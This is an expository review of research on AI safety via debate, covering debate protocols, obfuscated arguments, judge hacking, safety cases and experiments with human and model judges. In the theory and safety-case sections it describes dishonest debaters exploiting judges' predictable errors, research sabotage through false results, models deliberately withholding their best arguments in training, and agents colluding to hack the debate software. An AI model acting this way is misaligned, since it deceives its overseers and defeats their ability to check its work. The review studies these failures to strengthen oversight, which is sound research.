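Irving and colleagues' theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe protocols that work without it. They assume that people could write down a procedure for answering the question, even if carrying it out would take a person far too long. Some steps can rely on human judgement. For example, a procedure for deciding whether a drug is safe might have a doctor review every patient in a trial and judge whether the drug had probably caused each illness.

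The first debater carries out the procedure and states the result of every step. The second looks for a step with a wrong result. The judge then redoes only that step, and consults a person only if the step requires it. Checking a false report about 1,000 patients might therefore require one decision from the doctor instead of 1,000.

For a yes-or-no question, the first debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts "yes", and the second's is one minus that probability. The protocols guarantee that whichever debater argues for the correct answer can get the larger expected payoff with limited computing time, even if the opponent has much more computing power. The name "doubly efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater and the judge. The protocols also work for procedures with random steps. The halving method from the counting debate can't handle these,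 because a dishonest debater could choose "random" results that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely.

This defeats the 1,000-step argument only if the honest debater can check all 1,000 steps. It also doesn't help when a model has the right answer but can't reach it by a procedure people could have written down. A chess player who sees at a glance that a position is lost is in a similar situation.

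The same three researchers addressed that gap in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The two debaters now have different jobs.

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that would together support it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
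4. The debaters treat that claim in the same way, until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

The estimator now only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, rather than find the flaw. For the 1,000-step argument, it can say that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. This is accurate on average, since one step in 1,000 is wrong, and a prover who doesn't know which one gains nothing on average by challenging a step at random. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 steps are right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which gives Bob a numerical basis for his vague suspicion of the conclusion.

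But the estimator can give the same probabilities for a completely sound argument. The prover would then be right to say that 99.9% is too low for every step. But the judge would need thousands of checks to tell 99.9% from 100%, so the sound argument fails too.

The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely change the probability of the main one. The 1,000-step chain is very unstable, since lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's from 100% to 37%. The same reduction would hardly affect the conclusion of an argument from 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, any 600 of which would be enough. If an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent has.

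Besides stability, Irving requires that the prover know how to answer the claims correctly. Without the second condition, he points out, one could use a mathematical trick to rewrite any problem so that it seemed to have plenty of independent evidence.

How much this protocol helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. A historian can often support a conclusion with several sources, so losing one does little damage. But a single error can invalidate a mathematical proof or make a computer program insecure. Irving, who helped design the protocol, still said in 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

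### Predictable mistakes by the judge

All of these protocols end with a small question for the judge and depend on the answer. The judge doesn't always need to understand the whole subject to answer it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that a lemma contains the first mistake, and the other, Bob, says it follows from earlier results. The debate continues until they disagree about a single inference. For example, if they agree that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor must be unique too. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this follows. Alice can't switch to a different objection afterwards, because she said that this was the first mistake.

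Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example, with good reason. A debater might slip in an inference that only looks logical. People also show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Even trained judges make similar errors, such as anchoring on the first figure they hear. *AI safety via debate* relies on the opponent to expose bad arguments, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

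If a judge makes even a few predictable mistakes, a dishonest debater can exploit them to win. Suppose Alice and Bob are counting the primes from 1 to 128, of which there are 31. The judge can test every number correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Alice says there are 32 and adds the extra one to every range that contains 91. Bob traces the error to 91, but the judge rules that 91 is prime, so Alice wins. If she had honestly said 31, Bob could have attacked the ranges containing 91 and beaten her. The honest debater loses every time, even though the judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers.

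Random mistakes at the same rate would matter much less, because neither debater could predict them and steer the argument toward them. The theory of doubly-efficient debate avoids the issue by defining a correct answer in terms of the human judgements, so if the judges said 91 was prime, it would count as prime.

Winning in this way is called judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). The paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that juries with diverse members might reduce the danger, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

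A larger jury helps only on questions that most people would answer correctly. If 40% of people think that 91 is prime, a majority of seven randomly chosen jurors will be wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 40% for a single judge. If 60% of people think so, the majority will be wrong about 71% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. Because the debaters choose which question the jury finally answers, a jury that is more accurate than a single judge on average can still be easier to exploit. The relevant measure is therefore the jury's accuracy on the worst question the debaters can reach.

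Diversity helps if the jurors make different mistakes. Suppose one juror thinks 91 is prime, another thinks 57 is and a third thinks 51 is. None of these numbers is prime, and two of the three jurors get each one right, so a debater who claims that any of them is prime can exploit only one juror's mistake. Jurors who had all learned the same faulty rule would agree on the same wrong answer, as happened when Carro and colleagues gave most members of a panel of identical models the same false belief. It is hard to know in advance which people will make different mistakes. Jurors from different countries and professions may still all prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one.

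Voudouris and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss a case before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already suggested taking majority votes, giving more weight to people who do well on tests of judgement, improving the instructions, and training people to judge. In 2025, Irving again suggested using several judges, in a list of cognitive science research topics for the UK AI Security Institute.

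Their most modest suggestion, and perhaps the most practical, is to find out which kinds of question people can't judge reliably and not use debate for those. Identifying them requires questions with known answers. It also assumes that judges will have the same weaknesses on questions nobody can check.

### Small mistakes over many checks

Unpredictable mistakes also become a problem when a judge has to make many checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this for one person questioning one model. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. In the standard theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who sometimes makes mistakes, and allow for honest models that sometimes fail to answer adequately.

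The person accepts the model's claim after it has passed enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Merely asking the model to explain itself better doesn't count as a check. For example, a conference organiser may want to know whether a schedule has any clashes. If the organiser checks one of J requirements at random, such as a speaker's hours or the size of a room, a schedule with a clash has at least a 1 in J chance of failing.

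Suppose a check has a 50% chance of passing a false claim, the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks, and the model always answers adequately. A false claim passes each check at most 52% of the time, and a true one passes at least 98% of the time.

| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

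More checks reduce the false positive rate, but each one gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. Beyond a certain length, the review does more harm than good, and the person is probably getting tired.

This arithmetic also shows why checking more steps isn't enough to deal with an obfuscated argument. To have a 95% chance of finding one flaw among 1,000 steps, a person would have to check 950 of them. If they wrongly rejected an average of just one sound step in 1,000, checking that many would lead them to reject a completely sound argument about 61% of the time.

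Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks are better than one large one. Splitting a task makes each part easier but leaves less effort for each. In their example of checking the product of two tables of numbers, five small random tests meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort doesn't. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is, and they tested no people. They also cite a more discouraging 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

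This analysis is closer than the theory of debate to the situation of someone using a chatbot, since it involves one model and a fallible person. But it requires reliable figures for how often each kind of check passes a false claim and how often people carry out the check wrongly. These rates are easy enough to estimate for a conference schedule, but nobody knows them for a legal opinion or a medical explanation.

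### What a safety case needs besides a good judge

Even a perfect judge would not be enough to make a model trained by debate safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, of the kind that engineers write for nuclear plants. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Good human input is only one of the things they need. The others are:

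- A solution to obfuscated arguments, so that winning debates really does go with being honest.
- Exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model tried a wide enough range of strategies during training. A model that deliberately never tried its best arguments would learn little from the debates, and could keep its dishonest habits.
- Continued training while the agent is in use, so that it doesn't become less honest as its work changes.
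- A use in which a few errors are tolerable, because training of this kind can make a model honest most of the time but can't rule out a rare lie.

The last condition excludes any task where one dishonest act could be disastrous. Research sabotage is a better fit because a single false result usually does limited harm and colleagues have time to find it.

Debate needs exploration guarantees because the theorems describe the best strategies in a game, and training may not find them. In a 2018 example from Irving and colleagues, two agents learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Having agents play against older versions of themselves sometimes prevents such cycles. The training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* offer some encouraging evidence, since debate reduced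 the exploitation of a model judge.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Even people who take these gaps seriously disagree about whether anyone can close them. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI. gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript* that November. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, which means aligning AI that is much more intelligent than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed.

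Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that the time to slow AI development was already past. But he thinks researchers can work on the difficulties. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, looks for mathematical models of how an oversight method fails, and then for a method that provably avoids the failure in a simple setting. He hopes that a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour will help train itself to become better. He accepts that the opposite could also happen, and that some training methods may have no good outcome to settle into.

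Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, gives two reasons for his pessimism that bear directly on debate. He argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns from their feedback learns the errors too. He also argued that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find ways to cooperate, even if people tried to set them against each other.

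The judge who is wrong about 91 illustrates the first objection, and diverse juries are at best a partial answer to it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered something close to the second objection. They imagined an agent that hacks the debate software so that both agents win forever. The other agent could win honestly by reporting the attempt, but it would have to prefer winning one debate to sharing every later victory. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained agents would never try this, but they recognised that a system is probably not very stable if it is safe only because nobody tries to break it.

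## Do debates help human judges?

Researchers can't tell from the theory of debate whether people judge well enough for the honest side to win, so they have run experiments. In most of these, one side defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who picks the wrong side has approved a wrong answer, so the share of debates that the wrong side wins is the false positive rate.

### Arguments about a story the judge can open

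The first experiments with QuALITY found no benefit from arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for an answer, right or wrong, in up to 500 characters. The writers added one to three short quotations to each argument and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question. They could open the whole story or click a quotation to jump to its place in the text.

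For each question, a judge saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not help. Judges who said in a later survey that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

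Writers who argue separately can't answer each other as they would in a debate. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 after a trial, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges who had the story and quotations got 74.8% of questions right and 17.5% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. The difference was not significant. When the researchers made declining more attractive, both groups got about 13% wrong.

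Two people who checked a sample of the writers' arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for right answers higher than those for wrong ones, so the result was not simply due to poor writing. But someone with five minutes, the story and a few well-chosen quotations can often find the answer without any argument, so debate could help little in these experiments.

### Debates about a hidden story

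In the next experiment, the judges could not read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to the university's debate team and six were the researchers themselves. The debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and defended opposing answers. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote, with genuine quotations highlighted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

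Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy, where the single adviser had twice as much space per turn so that judges could read equally long arguments in both conditions. The researchers also ran both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers. They collected 413 sessions in total.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy: debate | Judges' accuracy: consultancy | Wrong answers approved: debate | Wrong answers approved: consultancy |
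|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 16% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 22% | 13% |

When people argued, debate was significantly better than consultancy (p = 0.04), and judges approved far fewer wrong answers. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancy.

GPT-4's results differ greatly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. When it debated, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate. An opponent can't help a judge much if the adviser's wrong arguments aren't misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can now out-persuade champion debaters, so the results with human debaters are probably a better guide to current models than those with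 GPT-4.

Accuracy also hides how costly the judges' mistakes were. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score for a session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who is 95% sure of a wrong answer scores about −4.3. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. In those conditions, judges were right at least 74% of the time and would still have scored better by refusing to take sides, because of their confident mistakes and the extra rounds.

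Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the key evidence from a misleading adviser. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked helpful evidence. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply.

These results have some weaknesses. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so practice and changes in who took part may have affected the comparison, though they used partial controls to check for this. There were also few participants, and they were unusually good at arguing. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right.

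### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues, whose experiment included the question about Teena's hike, used AI debaters throughout. In their main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen these judges from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well, without looking at how often they were right. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument.

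Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of assigned consultancies. Without any transcript, they got 60% right on a separate batch of 24 questions. Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read a finished debate. This is surprising, since a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever they find unclear.

To make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This resembles the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which led people to approve more wrong answers, but in a debate both sides become more persuasive. When another model judged, verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

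Making debaters more persuasive can help judges reach the truth if the honest debater gains more from it. An honest debater who searches harder for a convincing quotation may find one that settles the question. A dishonest debater can only find one that seems to settle it, and the opponent can respond by quoting the text that follows. A dishonest consultant has no opponent to do this. But choosing the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than thousands of rounds of training would, and a model trained that much might learn to deceive judges in ways an opponent can't expose.

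There is less evidence that persuasiveness has the same effect on people. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Persuasiveness may not explain the difference, because the weaker models may also have been worse at finding evidence, and the questions were different. People were also about equally accurate with both weaker models, although model judges had found Claude 2.1 much more persuasive than GPT-3.5, so what persuades a model may not persuade a person.

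Even the best debaters made poor use of the story. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater arguing for the right answer chose its quotations badly. The story often contained a line that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater didn't use it.

### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people often have opinions about before they judge a debate, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The two groups started out about equally accurate, because believing that masks work doesn't settle a question like that.

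Participants gave a first verdict, went through three rounds with GPT-4o advisers they could question, and then gave a final verdict. The advisers had relevant scientific sources and cited them. There were 448 debates and 448 assigned consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
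| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, a lead that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The lead was larger among people with mainstream views mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two leads (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't show that debate suits one group better than the other.

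Among people with mainstream views, debate's advantage over consultancy came from helping them keep correct answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under both methods, so adding an opposing debater didn't help them correct more of their mistakes.

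Misleading consultants talked many judges out of a correct answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong verdict, judges ended up agreeing in about 63% of sessions, although only 39% had started with that view. In debates, the wrong side won 30% of the time. Most judges gave up their answer when a consultant disputed it, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that people often resisted. About half gave up a correct answer, and three-quarters gave up a wrong one.

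Carro and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in October 2026. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

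Debate raised judges' accuracy significantly, from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92; p = 0.028), while assigned consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make these judges clearly better than chance. If all 92 had guessed after the debate, they would have got at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Comparing the final scores might be fairer. Debate led by 8.9 points, but with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish that debate was better, even though scores improved significantly only after debate and not after consultancy.

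In another experiment, people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed might watch a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it, but the gain was not significant (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests).

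Carro and colleagues think the benefit of a debate may carry over to a new question, because people did about as well on the new question as others did on the one debated. But the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse on the new question to 15 points better, so a large loss is possible. Neither result was far above chance, so there may have been little benefit to carry over.

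### Votes and confidence

Judges also differ widely in accuracy after seeing a debate, which suggests combining their verdicts. Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgements for each question. When they added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the one with the higher total, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is about what one would expect if judges made mistakes independently, since a majority of three such judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 96% of the time.

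Voting helps less when the judges are closer to guessing. Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts that people had already given in two of their experiments. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. That 65.3% is the highest accuracy any procedure reached with human judges in the study, but individual judges in the same sample were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Most of the gain of nearly 20 points therefore came from the debates, and counting votes added a few points at most.

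Discussing a debate after watching it did not clearly improve judges' accuracy in either of two experiments. In the first, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In the second, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

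The debaters in these studies had no chance to learn which mistakes their juries shared. A trained debater who learned them could make voting backfire, as in the example of the number 91.

Judges' confidence can also show which verdicts need a second look. In Khan and colleagues' finished debates, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, keeping only verdicts that met the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, so about a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong. Developers could train only on confident verdicts and send the rest to experts, but how much that would help depends heavily on the subject.

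Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231. They did much worse after consultancies, where a single adviser was wrong about half the time, scoring 0.335.

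### Better evidence or better judgement?

Debate judges were most accurate in the studies that hid a story from them, reaching 84% and 88%, compared with 70% on COVID-19 claims and 58% on Carro and colleagues' subjects. The studies differ in many ways, including the judges' experience and the length of the debates. But when the text is hidden, debate has an obvious way to help, because the debaters quote passages the judges can't otherwise see. Teena's reader may reach the right answer just because someone shows them the dinner scene.

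Several results suggest that much of the benefit of debate came from quotations. In the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped but arguments did not. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. When the same researchers gave a model judge quotations, arguments or both, it did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because debaters could use arguments to explain away the evidence.

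In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with debates than with human consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). A misleading consultant can quote at length and still avoid the one passage that would settle the question, while an opposing debater has good reason to quote it. Debate may therefore help by bringing out the evidence that matters, even if it doesn't improve the judge's reasoning.

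That would still help an overseer who has to assess a report on ten thousand documents and can read only a few of them. It would help less if the overseer lacked skill rather than information. Khan and colleagues expect debates to be useful only if they include evidence that the judge can verify. Without it, they point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true.

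To separate the effect of the evidence from that of the arguments, researchers could hide the story from human judges and show half of them a full debate and the other half only the quotations from it. If both groups did equally well, the arguments would not be helping. In their experiments with people, neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included a group that saw only quotations.

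These studies also don't show whether debate protects judges from fluency bias. None of them reports an experiment that changed how well an argument was written while keeping its claims and quotations the same. Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, and debate judges were right 86% to 92% of the time in both cases. But a longer argument can contain more evidence as well as more polish, and an argument may be more persuasive simply because it quotes a better passage.

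Michael and colleagues come closest to measuring how often rhetoric misleads judges. In their list of errors, they blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of the wrong verdicts in both human debates and human consultancies, or about two cases in each. This probably misses many cases, since a judge who believes a claim because it reads well may sincerely give the claim itself as the reason. Rahman and colleagues found that debaters and consultants relied mainly on conflicting evidence and seldom on stories or appeals to emotion, but this finding describes the content of their arguments rather than how well they expressed them.

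### A rival that is wrong half the time

In these experiments, debate outperformed assigned consultancy, in which judges could not safely trust the adviser. Michael and colleagues chose this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, with an adviser who sometimes tries to deceive. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, in ordinary use a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, which no experimenter has assigned to it.

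Rahman and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If an adviser picks the right answer with probability a, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a).

This gives about 61% when a is one half, close to the judges' actual 60%. It reaches debate's 70% when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, it gives about 75%, so consultancy would beat debate. People who knew their adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, so the real break-even point might be lower.

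Simply accepting the model's answers is even harder to beat in the QuALITY experiments. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model with the full story answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Someone who copied its answers would probably have done better than the 88% people scored by judging debates. The comparison is rough because people judged only 47 questions, but it shows how much more accurate a model can be than the procedure meant to check it.

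Deferring to the model works only while it is honest and usually right, and oversight is meant to catch the cases where it is dishonest or wrong. A fair test would therefore use answers the model chose itself and report results separately for those it got wrong. On those questions, the debater with the right answer would have to defend an answer the model had rejected, and might do it badly. The false positive rates of 12% to 42% in these debates are averages over all the questions, and the rate on the model's mistakes could be higher.

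No published test seems to have shown that an oversight method helps human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model, a gap that *Confirmation bias* pointed out in July 2025. The most recent study with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, again used an adviser who argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

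## Do debates help weaker models judge stronger ones?

Researchers have tested debate much more widely with language models as judges than with people, partly because models are cheap and fast. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Training a model to debate requires even more verdicts, because every practice debate needs one. Developers may also use one generation of models to supervise the next, in which case the judge isn't a stand-in for a person and its own mistakes are the ones that matter.

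Results with model judges may not hold for people. A judge and debaters from the same family of models have learned from similar data, so they may miss the same errors. People have different weaknesses, such as tiredness and strong opinions. But experiments with models include open consultancy, a comparison that experiments with people largely lack.

### Debate compared with answering alone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, took 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the QuALITY experiments. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same information, and the questions covered subjects such as maths, science and logic. The last dataset used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. The judges were the same model and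 three weaker ones, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions.

Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues consider assigned consultancy a weak baseline. The table compares judges that see a debate with judges that answer the question alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
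| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was strong enough not to need them. The two judges in between are the best guide to oversight, and debate helped them little or not at all when they could see the same information as the debaters. Even when debate did help, every judge did better when it could read the article itself. The researchers suspect that training had prepared these models to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

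They also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. With a single adviser, judges did well when the adviser was right and badly when it was wrong. When a second debater opposed it, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

This tradeoff is a bad one if the only aim is overall accuracy. When the adviser is right 84% of the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of more than five points on its wrong ones. Open consultancy gave judges equal or better overall accuracy in most of these comparisons. Debate makes more sense when approving a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in training.

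### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on programming problems and on logic puzzles that require working out how one grid turns into another. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, solution and arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic.

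They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. For each kind of answer, the F1 score is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For correct answers, a hit is a correct answer that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it approves, and a miss is a correct answer that it rejects. For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that approves everything from a model that is right 80% of the time has an F1 score of 0.89 for correct answers but zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

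| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

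Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected about the same share of correct answers as before. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Running two consultants used about as much computing power as a debate but did not match its results on the programming problems.

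Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a judge who has read only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was barely better than the judge. The judge also checked fewer solutions after reading the critic's argument, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough to make debate work.

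The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers calculated the checking rates only for correct verdicts. The rates don't show how often a judge checked before following a critic into a mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reports that judges often did follow mistaken critics. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect that judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

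If so, much of the benefit came from letting a strong model grade another copy of itself, which is useful as long as the critic is trying to be accurate. These critics were not rewarded for winning, and their mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers rather than inventing faults. We therefore can't infer much from their performance about how a critic that has learned to win would behave.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

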